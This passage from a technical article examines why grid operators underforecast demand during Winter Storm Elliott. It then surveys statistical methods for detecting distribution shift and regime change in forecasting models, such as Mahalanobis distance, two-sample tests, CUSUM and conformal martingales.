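The slides also list PJM's ten highest winter peaks before Elliott, which ranged from 136,419 to 143,434 MW. The oldest was in February 2007 and the latest on 31 January 2019. PJM had records of ten days with more load than 23 December 2022, but all ten were too old for its training data, which began about five months after the last of them. The peak on 23 December wasn't high for a winter. PJM notes that it roughly matched the "50/50" forecast for the season, meaning the peak that PJM had an even chance of exceeding that winter. PJM lacked an example of such a load on a Christmas weekend, after such a steep fall in temperature.

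The models' training data did not include these conditions, partly because PJM had used only three years of history. A longer history might have helped the models learn more about extreme cold, but it would have contained few cold Christmas weekends, if any. Using older data also has a drawback, since a model trained on data from 2014 partly learns how people heated their homes that year.

TVA's seasonal forecast shows that old weather records can't replace old load records. To estimate how high winter demand could go, TVA feeds hourly temperatures from as far back as 1960 into models trained on the latest three years. The inputs therefore include many very cold days, but the models have to extrapolate how today's customers would respond to them. For the winter of 2022–23, TVA calculated a 10% chance that demand would exceed 34,363 MW. During Elliott, demand would have reached about 35,000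 MW if TVA had not cut it. One winter above that level doesn't prove the estimate wrong, though an underestimate would be consistent with how electric heating behaves.

Several operators had procedures for unfamiliar weather. When TVA finds no similar event in the last three years, its forecasters look further back and adjust the short-term forecast. Duke Energy, which serves much of the Carolinas, usually picks the highest of three vendors' forecasts for an extremely cold day. Even so, most of the operators FERC studied significantly underestimated peak demand during the storm.

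It is easier to tell that a day will be unlike the training data than to predict its load. Before the storm, forecasters had enough information to distrust their models' output, but no data from which to work out the right number. MISO's spokesman told S&P Global that no December day in its records came close to the temperatures expected for 23 December, and staff could have made that comparison before the storm.

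### The same storm on other grids

FERC examined forecasts for PJM and seven systems to its south, made one, two, three and four days ahead of each of the two worst days. Only eight of these 64 forecasts were too high, whereas the expected number would have been 32 if errors were equally likely in either direction. The errors were far from independent because one storm caused them all, which is also why neighboring grids could not count on each other's surplus. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December. These averages can't be compared directly with PJM's day-ahead errors because they include forecasts made up to four days ahead, which were generally less accurate.

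Two of the eight systems routinely add a margin to their forecasts, and they had the lowest errors for 24 December. The system that serves Louisville and much of Kentucky adds 5%, and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, adds 100 MW, or about 1.8% of its winter peak. This is encouraging, but two systems on one day are weak evidence, and Santee Cooper's margin is too small to explain much of the difference between its error and the average of 8.51%.

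S&P Global collected figures from three operators outside that group:

| Operator | Day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Residual (MW) | Error as a share of actual load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | +5,883 | 8.0% |
| MISO | 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | +5,883 | 5.6% |
| SPP | Storm peak | – | – | – | 9% |

The residuals for ERCOT and MISO are identical to the megawatt. This could be a coincidence, since each is consistent with the percentage S&P Global printed beside it, but a copying error is also possible. The MISO figure is less certain because *IMM Quarterly Report* (Patton, 2023), from MISO's independent market monitor, gives a peak of 107,000 MW for the same day. If the forecast figure is right, the error would then be about 6.5%.

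The grid operators' errors were more alike than their causes. MISO blamed a lack of similar days in its data. SPP had too little experience of extreme wind chill to know how it would affect load. It also suspected that its models may have lowered their forecasts because their inputs included snow and ice that never came. If so, that error began with a wrong input, as it does when a temperature forecast is wrong.

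Part of ERCOT's 8% error came from a software upgrade and the switch to a backup forecast, and was avoidable even without relevant training data. After ERCOT upgraded its main forecasting system on 6 December, the forecasts subtracted the effect of holidays twice, which staff noticed in the days before the storm. The vendor, Itron, denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT had relied on other forecasts during Elliott. An ERCOT forecaster later described the backup as less accurate than the main system would have been. ERCOT's vice president of system operations also said the cold arrived "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had predicted.

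PJM and ERCOT both adjusted their forecasts for lower holiday demand, but each adjustment was the wrong size or came at the wrong time. Other operators gave FERC similar accounts, and most had expected the holiday to reduce load, but the cold far outweighed that effect.

New England's grid operator forecast its peak demand almost exactly. Its spokesman, Matt Kakley, could not point to one reason, but he noted that people there rely less on electric heating and that the cold may have been closer to normal, which would have given the models more comparable days to draw on. This fits the idea that unfamiliar cold caused the errors elsewhere, but the comparison isn't clean, because a region with little electric heating would see less extra demand whether or not its models had data on similar weather. The operator's forecasts were also less accurate outside the peak hours, after the Arctic air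 had moved further east than projected.

### Forecast error and plant failure

Power plant failures were the main cause of the emergency in PJM's region. Before the storm, PJM had called more than 155,750 MW of capacity into service for 23 December, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023), or about 158,000 MW, according to its later analysis. Either amount would have covered the actual peak of 136,010 MW with about 20,000 MW to spare.

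The plants then began to fail. The table gives PJM's figures for load and for the capacity that was out of service:

| Hour ending | Load (MW) | Capacity out of service (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a.m., 23 December | 88,237 | 13,449 |
| 1 p.m. | 115,048 | 24,032 |
| 6 p.m. | 130,856 | 33,040 |
| 10 p.m. | 133,096 | 36,054 |
| 1 a.m., 24 December | 124,757 | 38,368 |
| 6 a.m. | 122,172 | 46,036 |

Between 5 a.m. and 6 p.m. on 23 December, outages grew by 19,591 MW, more than twice the forecast error. Subtracting that from 158,000 MW leaves about 138,400 MW, only 2,400 MW above the evening's peak, before any allowance for reserves or exports. If load had peaked at the forecast 127,000 MW, the margin would have been about 11,400 MW. This rough arithmetic suggests that the failed plants used up most of the original margin and the forecast error used up most of the rest.

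By the morning of 24 December, unavailable plants mattered far more than the forecast error. About 47,000 MW was unavailable, roughly five times the error. Most of this was forced outages (unplanned breakdowns), and the rest included plants that missed their start times and pumped-storage plants whose reservoirs PJM had been unable to refill overnight. Gas plants made up about 70% of the outages. PJM got less than an hour's notice, or none, in 92% of cases.

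PJM had allowed for some failures, but it relied too much on recent years, as it had in its demand forecast. Outage rates had peaked at 7.9% and 7.6% in the two previous winters, and in Elliott the rate was 24%. The planners had based their expectations on the usual 5–10%, although the rate had reached 22% in the closest precedent, the polar vortex of January 2014. PJM also got less from demand response than it expected. On the evening of 23 December it called for 4,336 MW of cuts and received about 1,100 MW. The next morning it expected about 7,400 MW and received about 2,400 MW.

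The forecast error and the plant outages were partly connected. FERC found that many gas plants were unavailable because they hadn't arranged fuel in advance, and by the time operators called on them, there was no gas left to buy. PJM also had about 3,000 MW of plants that couldn't start quickly enough once it needed them. A higher demand forecast would have given operators a reason to commit some of these plants earlier, though it wouldn't have helped plants with frozen equipment.

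PJM did not have to shed load, which means deliberately cutting off customers to keep the grid in balance. Several of its neighbors did, including TVA and Duke, which together with other southeastern systems cut more than 5,400 MW at various times. FERC calls this the largest controlled load shedding in the history of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the country east of the Rockies.

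Winter Storm Uri, in February 2021, was more clearly a supply failure. FERC puts the load shed in Texas at 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million people there lost power, some for up to four days. Demand also exceeded the forecasts, according to Richard Glick, who chaired FERC at the time of Elliott. But at the worst point more than 65,000 MW of generation had failed across Texas and the south-central states, mostly because plants weren't ready for the cold or couldn't get gas. Natural gas production in Texas had fallen by 70%. With a perfect demand forecast, ERCOT would have known how large the shortage would be but still wouldn't have had the power to cover it.

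### January 2024 and January 2026

Forecasts and power plants both did much better in the next severe cold. PA Environment Daily (2024), summarizing PJM's review of a cold week in January 2024, reports that the operator's forecasts stayed within 3% of the actual peaks. Forced outages peaked at 16,119 MW, about a third of the level in Elliott, and matched what PJM had anticipated. Gas plants in particular improved, partly because gas production and pipelines remained reliable.

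The improvement in forecasting is hard to attribute to any one change. After Elliott, PJM hired an independent party to look for ways to improve its forecasting. PJM's models may also have learned from the storm, which by 2024 fell within the latest three years of data. January 2024 was also easier to forecast in one respect, because the cold didn't coincide with Christmas.

PJM's forecasts in January 2026 had more mixed results. The average error that month was well within PJM's target, but the 7.65% error on 27 January was a larger percentage than on either day of Elliott. This time the forecast was too high, so PJM had more power than it needed.

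The evidence suggests that ordinary accuracy has stayed good and plants have become more reliable, but that extreme cold can still produce errors as large as those of Elliott. PJM may now lean towards high forecasts in extreme cold after seeing the consequences of a low one in 2022, but a single day isn't enough to establish that. Neither January tested PJM on a sudden freeze over a holiday weekend.

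The models may also lose Elliott from their training data. The models PJM used in December 2022 had training data ending in the middle of that year. If PJM updates the three-year window every summer, the data for the winter of 2026–27 will run from mid-2023 to mid-2026. They will include the cold of January 2024 and January 2026, but not the Christmas weekend of 2022.

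## Can a check on the inputs show in advance that a forecast is unreliable?

If Winter Storm Elliott drops out of PJM's training data, the next storm like it will again be new to the models. PJM could detect this before the storm arrives, because the inputs to a day-ahead forecast are available a day before the load they help to predict. Software can raise an alarm when those inputs look unusual compared with the training data. This check doesn't require the actual load, because it looks only for changes in P(X), the distribution of the inputs.

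### Ranges and similar days

The simplest check records the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. It works for any shape of distribution, and false alarms are rare. If the past *n* days and the new day are independent and come from the same distribution, each day is equally likely to have the highest value, and the same is true of the lowest. The new day therefore sets a record high or low with probability 2 / (*n* + 1). With three years of daily data, that is 0.18% for each input. For a model with 28 temperature inputs, one for each of PJM's weather stations, the check would give a false alarm on at most about 5% of days. The true figure would be lower because neighboring stations tend to set records together.

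PJM already uses a similar check to tell power plant owners when to prepare for cold weather. It can issue a Cold Weather Alert when forecast temperatures approach 10°F or below. On 21 December 2022 it issued one for its western region, covering 23 December. PJM left out the rest of its territory that day, according to its review of the storm, because no forecast there came close to 10°F. The alert doesn't warn forecasters to distrust the load models, but an operator could set a second threshold for that, based on the coldest days in the training data.

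A range check tests each input separately, so it misses unusual combinations, such as a familiar temperature on an unfamiliar kind of day. A forecaster can check for these by defining what makes a past day similar, such as the same month and a temperature within 5°F, and counting the matches.

MISO made a search of this kind for Elliott and found no match among past December days, its spokesman told S&P Global. The search needed only past weather and the temperature forecast, so MISO could have run it before the storm. In *Market Operations During Severe Weather Events*, an article for the power-industry association ESIG, MISO staff similarly called the cold historic for December compared with 30-year averages.

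The meaning of a zero count depends on which past days the forecaster searches. MISO's statement covers only December. A search of all winter months might have found matches in February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri. A model could have learned from those days how severe cold affects heating demand, but not how Christmas affects electricity use.

A search for similar past days is also more likely to find none as the definition of "similar" gets narrower. Suppose that three years of data contain 6 days close to the forecast temperature and 30 days in the Christmas period. If the two coincide only by chance, the expected number of days with both is 6 × 30 / 1,095 = 0.16, so the search will probably find none. If the forecaster also requires similar wind, snow and day of the week, many ordinary days will have no match either. To judge whether a zero is informative, an operator can run the same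 search for every past day, leaving that day out, and see how often it finds no match for days that the model forecast well.

### Distance from the training data

A distance measure replaces the count with a number that grows as the inputs become more unusual. The most common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each input varies and how the inputs move together. Let x be the new inputs, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. The squared distance is:

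D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two inputs that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have correlation ρ, this becomes:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the temperatures at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on the same day, relative to their seasonal averages, have a correlation of 0.9. On one day, both are 2 standard deviations above average, or (2, 2). On another, the morning temperature is 2 above and the evening temperature is 2 below, or (2, −2).

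| Day | Calculation | D² |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 | 4.2 |
| (2, −2) | (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 | 80 |

Each temperature alone is equally ordinary on both days. If temperatures follow a bell curve, about 5% of days are at least that far from the average. But D² is much larger on the second day, because the difference between the two temperatures varies much less than their sum. In standardized units, the sum has a variance of 3.8 and the difference has a variance of 0.2. On the first day the sum is 4 and the difference is zero, so D² = 4² / 3.8 = 4.2. On the second day the sum is zero and the difference is 4, so D² = 4² / 0.2 = 80. If the pair follows a two-dimensional bell curve, D² exceeds 4.2 on 12% of days and should practically never reach 80.

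Temperatures fell sharply in parts of the eastern United States during Winter Storm Elliott. FERC reports a fall of 42 degrees in Charleston, West Virginia, on 23 December. A distance measure that accounts for the correlation between hours can be large on such a day even if no single hour is far outside the usual range.

The combination of cold and a holiday is harder to handle because a holiday is a yes-or-no input. Suppose that 3% of days are holidays, coded as 1, and that holidays are no colder or warmer than other days. Being a holiday then adds 0.97 / 0.03 ≈ 32 to D². A holiday with average temperatures scores 32, a working day 3 standard deviations colder than average scores 9, and an equally cold holiday scores 41. The cold holiday correctly gets the highest score, but any threshold low enough to flag the cold working day will also flag every holiday.

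Comparing holidays only with other holidays fixes this. The average holiday then scores 0 and the cold holiday scores 9. However, the average and the spread then come from about 33 days instead of 1,095, and few of those days are in winter. The training data for PJM's Elliott forecast covered only three Christmases.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, but summer and winter days form separate clusters in load data. The average for the whole year lies between them, so a strange day in the gap can look ordinary. Measuring distance within each season helps, but it leaves less data for estimating the covariance matrix. For 28 weather stations, the matrix contains 406 different numbers, and three winters have only about 270 days. Errors in those numbers can change D² a lot. If the correlation in the example were 0.8 instead of 0.9,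 the D² of the second day would be 40 instead of 80.

Density measures estimate how many training cases lie close to the new one, so they can follow several clusters or a curved pattern as well as a single cloud. However, they need much more data. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100 cells for two inputs and 100,000 for five, while three years contain only 26,280 hours. With five inputs, most of the cells would be empty even if nothing had changed.

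### Comparing groups of days

Range checks, counts and distances can all be applied to a single day. A two-sample test compares a group of new days with a group of old ones to check whether both could have come from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. For every temperature *z*, it takes the share of old days at or below *z*, F_old(*z*), and the same share for new days, F_new(*z*). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

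Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

When a forecast has several inputs, the analyst tests each one separately and uses a stricter threshold, because more tests produce more false alarms. The Bonferroni correction sets this threshold by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs together. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a value near 1 for two similar days and near 0 for two very different ones. The usual estimate is:

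MMD² = (average similarity between two old days) + (average similarity between two new days) − 2 × (average similarity between an old day and a new day)

If nothing has changed, new days resemble old days as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. To decide whether a result is too large to be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates the result each time.

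A third option is to train a classifier to tell old days from new ones. If it does better than guessing on days held back from its training, the two groups differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) studies this approach, which can find complicated differences and show which days look newest. But it needs a lot of data. With ten held-out days, five old and five new, the classifier has to get nine right to pass at the 5% level, because guessing gets at least eight right 5.5% of the time. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small data sets, since part of the sample goes into training.

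None of these tests works well for a single unusual day, which is what a forecaster faces before a storm. The MMD estimate requires pairs of new days, so it is undefined for just one. A classifier would need that day for training and have none left for testing.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can still run, but it uses only the day's rank, so a day one degree colder than the record gives the same result as a day thirty degrees colder. With 1,095 old days, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) is 2 / 1,096 = 0.00182. With 28 weather stations and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 28 = 0.00179. The smallest p-value is above this threshold, so no temperature could trigger the alarm. The Mahalanobis distance keeps growing as the day gets colder, so it is the better choice here despite its assumptions.

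Two-sample tests also assume that the cases in each group are independent, as *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) sets out. Weather data breaks this assumption because consecutive days tend to have similar weather. Seven days of one cold spell are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, so a test that counts them separately will raise too many alarms. Hourly data adds more numbers but little independent information. The tests are better suited to slower changes, such as a gradual shift in the mix of days over several seasons, provided that the analyst compares each January with earlier Januaries and not with the whole year.

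### How many cases the tests needed in practice

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the best-known comparison of these tests, *Failing Loudly*, on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small color photographs. They added noise to the test images, rotated or enlarged them, removed examples of one class, or made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of each change and the share of images affected, then ran the tests on between 10 and 10,000 new images with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how often three of the methods detected the change.

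| Method | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained neural network | 20% | 40% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 11% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

These averages combine very different cases. With 20 images, the first method detected 54% of large changes and none of the small ones. It needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of the small changes.

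The exact rates for images won't apply to electricity, but needing many cases is a serious problem for daily forecasts, because 50 cases take seven weeks to collect. The images were also independent of each other, unlike consecutive days. Rabanser and colleagues left data with strong correlation over time as an open question.

The most successful method used the model's outputs instead of the raw images. For load forecasting, the equivalent would be to check whether tomorrow's forecast looks unusual. This would probably not have helped PJM on 22 December, because its forecast peak for the next day was well below earlier winter records. A model can produce an ordinary-looking output from strange inputs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that any compression of the inputs can hide a shift, though they expected this to be rare unless someone caused it deliberately.

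### Why the lockdowns would not have raised an alarm

An input check cannot detect a concept shift, even with unlimited data. If P(X) stays the same, any calculation that uses only X will have the same distribution of results before and after the shift. A check that raises false alarms on 1% of normal days would also have raised an alarm on 1% of lockdown days, however far load had fallen. In Israel, its temperature input would have been 21°C on each of the three March dates.

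Recent load is a partial exception among the inputs. One day into a lockdown, yesterday's load is low for yesterday's temperature, and a Mahalanobis distance that includes both can detect the mismatch. But this check uses outcomes, as tests on residuals do, so it comes too late for the first day. An operator can also add inputs that reflect the change directly, such as data on people's movements, but must think of the right input beforehand.

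### When new conditions are harmless

Input checks also raise alarms when the forecast is accurate. A record-warm January day is new to a model, but with little heating or air conditioning in use, its load may be easy to predict. Dispatchers who get alarms on every such day may start to ignore them.

Rabanser and colleagues found two harmless shifts of this kind. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new ones from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. With enough data, a test can also detect differences far too small to matter. The tests flagged the official split of the handwritten digits into training and test sets, which was supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

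The team judged whether a shift was harmful by obtaining correct labels for the images that looked most novel and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them. This worked with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images. A day-ahead forecaster can't use this method in advance because the label is tomorrow's load, which isn't known yet.

More recent research tries to identify harmful shifts without labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method based on disagreement between several versions of a model. D3M trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs instead of one. It then draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range, records how often each set differs from the main prediction, and uses the highest disagreement rate as the test statistic. This statistic is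 first calculated for many batches of familiar data. In deployment, D3M raises an alarm if the statistic for a new batch is higher than for nearly all the familiar batches.

The idea is that versions of a model trained on the same data will agree on an input, even a new one, if the training data determine the answer, and disagree if they don't. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three data sets where they knew the model had become less accurate. The table shows how often four methods raised an alarm on two of those data sets, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

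| Method | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 50 patients | Lymph-node images, 10 images | Lymph-node images, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 89% | 99% |
| A variant of the Mahalanobis distance | 11% | 66% | 16% | 89% |
| A version of MMD | 9% | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 15% | 98% | 11% | 59% |

D3M had the clearest advantage with only ten cases. However, its results on the heart data varied widely between runs, and the classifier did much better with 50 patients. Detectron, an earlier method that also relies on disagreement, did about as well as D3M overall, but it has to keep the training data and retrain models while it monitors.

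The team also tested a harmless shift. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-year periods. The model's accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients of other ages, accuracy did fall, and all the methods they compared detected the change.

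For load forecasting, this approach could separate a record-warm January day, on which the versions should agree, from extreme cold, in which they may extrapolate differently. But the versions can also agree on a wrong forecast. If they all extend the same straight line to temperatures at which heat pumps switch to backup heating, they will all forecast too little demand. D3M's theoretical guarantees hold only under assumptions about the kind of shift. It also uses only inputs, so a lockdown would leave the disagreement unchanged. And Nguyen and colleagues designed it for classification and for batches of cases, so a forecaster would have to adapt it to monitor predictions of a quantity for a single day.

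An alarm may also come from faulty data. If a weather station starts reporting Celsius instead of Fahrenheit, its readings can look like a cold front. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce changes in the population and in the data pipeline on older data with known outcomes, then measure how the model performs. In their experiments with simulated faults, treating the two kinds of change separately generally gave better estimates of current accuracy and of how much a repair would help. An operator could test the effect of a faulty station by introducing the same error into past temperatures and forecasting the known loads for those days again. This would not work for cold unlike that of any past day, because there would be no suitable outcomes to compare with the forecast.

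Other recent methods also use some outcomes as they arrive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many generated by another model. Their method raises an alarm when the model's average loss has clearly risen by more than a chosen tolerance, and it limits the rate of false alarms without assumptions about the data. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild covariate shifts and classifies harmful shifts as either concept shifts or extreme covariate shifts. This classification requires outcomes, because a concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged.

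## How soon do forecast errors reveal that the regime has changed?

A lockdown changes electricity demand without changing the weather or the calendar, so a forecast based on those inputs reveals it only through its errors. PJM's peak forecast is off by about 2% on an ordinary day, so a 4% error might be the start of a regime change or just a bad day. One error is rarely enough to tell which, and each further day of waiting delays detection.

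### Adding up the errors

The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The analyst first standardizes each day's residual by subtracting the average residual from normal times and dividing by the standard deviation. With zₜ for the result on day *t*, the rule is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ reaches h

The sum starts at zero. Subtracting the slack k each day keeps ordinary errors from building up, and the floor at zero keeps a run of low residuals from hiding a later run of high ones. This sum detects load above the forecast. To detect load below it, as in a lockdown, the analyst runs a second sum on −zₜ.

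A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. If every residual is 3 standard deviations high, the sum grows by 2.5 a day and reaches the alarm threshold of 5 on day 2. If every residual is 1 standard deviation high, it grows by 0.5 a day and reaches the threshold on day 10. Real errors vary at random, so the alarm can come somewhat earlier or later.

A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. The table shows this for a single sum with k = 0.5. The false-alarm figures come from a standard approximation for independent errors that follow a bell curve.

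| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Alarm for a steady error of 1 standard deviation | Alarm for a steady error of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 days | Day 8 | Day 2 |
| 5 | 940 days | Day 10 | Day 2 |
| 8 | 19,100 days (52 years) | Day 16 | Day 4 |

Raising the threshold h from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about twenty times rarer and delays the alarm for a large shift by only two days. An operator who worries mainly about large shifts can therefore set a high threshold.

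*DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, runs four detectors, including a CUSUM on the residuals. To limit false alarms, it reports a shift only when at least three of them detect one. One of the four tests only the inputs, so in a pure concept shift the other three must all detect the change, and the slowest of them determines the delay.

### The forecast deadline adds to the delay

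An alarm can't improve a forecast that has already gone out. In *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, Nikseresht (2026) assumes that the forecast for the whole next day goes out at 10 a.m. At that time, the latest day with complete errors is the previous day.

Suppose a lockdown starts on a Monday and causes errors of 3 standard deviations. The CUSUM reaches 5 and raises an alarm at the end of Tuesday, when that day's load is complete. The forecasts for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday have already gone out under the old assumptions, and Wednesday morning's forecast is for Thursday, so the alarm on day 2 first helps on day 4. For a shift of 1 standard deviation, the alarm first helps on day 12.

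A forecaster could detect a regime change a day sooner by using the current morning's errors, but errors from only part of a day can be misleading, as they were for PJM's staff during Winter Storm Elliott.

### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

CUSUM requires the analyst to know the average error in normal times, whereas the Page–Hinkley test estimates it from the incoming data. The test takes the difference between each error and the average error so far, subtracts a small tolerance, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total rises far enough above its lowest value. Measuring from the lowest value has the same effect as CUSUM's floor at zero. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) describes a similar statistic for absolute residuals, calculated after setting aside isolated outliers so that a single extreme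 value doesn't count as a regime change.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent errors and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. The threshold falls as the parts get longer, so a few days of new errors can reveal only a large change, while several months can reveal a small one.

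### Betting that something has changed

An analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days, if the tests are independent. A conformal test martingale allows daily checks without this problem. It assumes only that the errors are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that every ordering of the same errors is equally likely, so the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

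Each day, the analyst gives the new outcome a score, such as the size of the residual, and ranks it among the earlier scores. The result is a conformal p-value:

pₜ = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1)

Here *n* is the number of earlier scores, the new score counts as equal to itself, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. If today's error is the third largest of 100, the p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as the errors are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

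A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the p-values will not be evenly spread. Before each p-value arrives, the gambler chooses a function that converts it into a multiplier for their wealth. The multiplier must average 1 over all p-values from 0 to 1, which makes the game fair when nothing has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes the bet 1.5 − p, which pays off when errors are unusually large. A p-value of 0.7 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.8 and a p-value of 0.3 multiplies it by 1.2, so after one day of each the gambler has $0.96. If a lockdown then pushes every p-value down to 0.01, the wealth grows by 49% a day and passes $100 on the twelfth day of the lockdown.

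The wealth is a martingale, meaning its expected value tomorrow equals its value today. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this property to show that if the analyst raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. For an alarm at $100, that probability is at most 1%.

Suppose that, with nothing changed, a gambler who starts with $1 would reach $100 with probability *q*. If the gambler stopped at that moment, they would end up with at least 100*q* dollars on average. But no stopping rule can turn $1 into more than $1 on average in a fair game without borrowing, so *q* is at most 1%. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the monitor runs, so the analyst can check after every observation without raising the false-alarm probability.

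An e-process is a more general measure of evidence with the same property. It is never negative, and if nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the analyst chooses to stop. Its probability of ever reaching 100 is therefore also at most 1%. A weighted average of e-processes is another e-process, so an analyst can combine several betting strategies without knowing beforehand which will work.

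CUSUM's guarantee is weaker. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a detector with a finite average time to a false alarm is certain to raise one eventually. A long average doesn't rule out early false alarms either. A rule that raises a false alarm on day 1 half the time and on day 1,999 otherwise averages 1,000 days. A grid operator may accept an occasional false alarm in order to detect changes sooner. *Betting on Moments* (2026) discusses conformal versions of CUSUM for deciding when to retrain a model, which also reduce the effect of wealth lost early on.

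### Changes that come after a long quiet period

Betting aggressively speeds up detection but loses more wealth in normal times. In one simulation, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use the payoff 0.15 × p^(−0.85), which multiplies the wealth by 7.5 when the p-value is 0.01 and by 0.27 when it is 0.5. On average, two ordinary days cancel the gain from one day with a p-value of 0.01. At that rate, a lockdown after a normal year would take about half a year longer to detect than one at the start of monitoring.

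Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay of standard conformal martingales can grow in proportion to the quiet period before the change. They propose starting a new gambler every day, each with a small share of the initial money, and adding up the results. Gamblers who start just after the change have no earlier losses to recover. In the simulation, where the data shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, this made detection up to about 350 times faster.

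No algorithm can reduce the detection delay below a certain limit if its probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay bounded. For late changes, that limit is roughly the natural logarithm of the time before the change, divided by a measure of how different the old and new data are. For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by *d* standard deviations, the measure is d²/2. After 1,000 days without a change, the shortest possible delay is about 14 days for a shift of 1 standard deviation and 1.5 days for a shift of 3.

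New errors also delay detection because they join the sample against which the method ranks later ones, so after some weeks of lockdown a large error no longer looks unusual. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes this as contamination.

Keeping the comparison sample fixed avoids contamination, but a finite sample gives only an estimate of the usual distribution of errors. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) therefore applies a penalty to every bet to account for this uncertainty. With three years of daily errors and 95% confidence, the simplest version of the penalty requires the average p-value to move more than 0.041 away from 0.5 before a bet gains anything. With one year, the threshold is 0.071. The method also uses restarts. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, it detected shifts in artificial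 and image data two to five times faster than earlier conformal methods, but 4,000 observations would take eleven years to collect from a daily forecast.

### Ignoring harmless changes in the inputs

A standard martingale also reacts to harmless changes. If a model always has larger errors on cold days, the martingale grows in a cold month even though the forecasts are no worse than usual for such weather. The weighted conformal martingales of Prinster and colleagues account for this by giving earlier errors from cold days more weight in the ranking when cold days become more common. The weights come from a classifier that distinguishes new inputs from old ones.

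A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If it and the main martingale both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work. If only the main martingale does, the likely cause is a concept shift.

The team tested how quickly methods detected concept shifts in data on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, with a false-alarm probability of 1%. The weighted method needed between 116 and 190 observations on average, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked how often outcomes fell outside their prediction intervals. With one forecast error per day, even the weighted method would take four to six months to detect a shift.

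Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding a missing assumption, that each new data point may depend on the values of earlier data but not on their order. Electricity forecasts rarely satisfy this, because yesterday's error usually predicts today's better than last month's does.

Conformal martingales can also miss harmful shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports 50 simulated runs in which the shift came early in deployment and cut the model's accuracy by more than 10%. The martingales detected it in only a small fraction of the runs. If the shift happens before monitoring starts, all the errors come from the new conditions, so there is no change for the martingale to detect.

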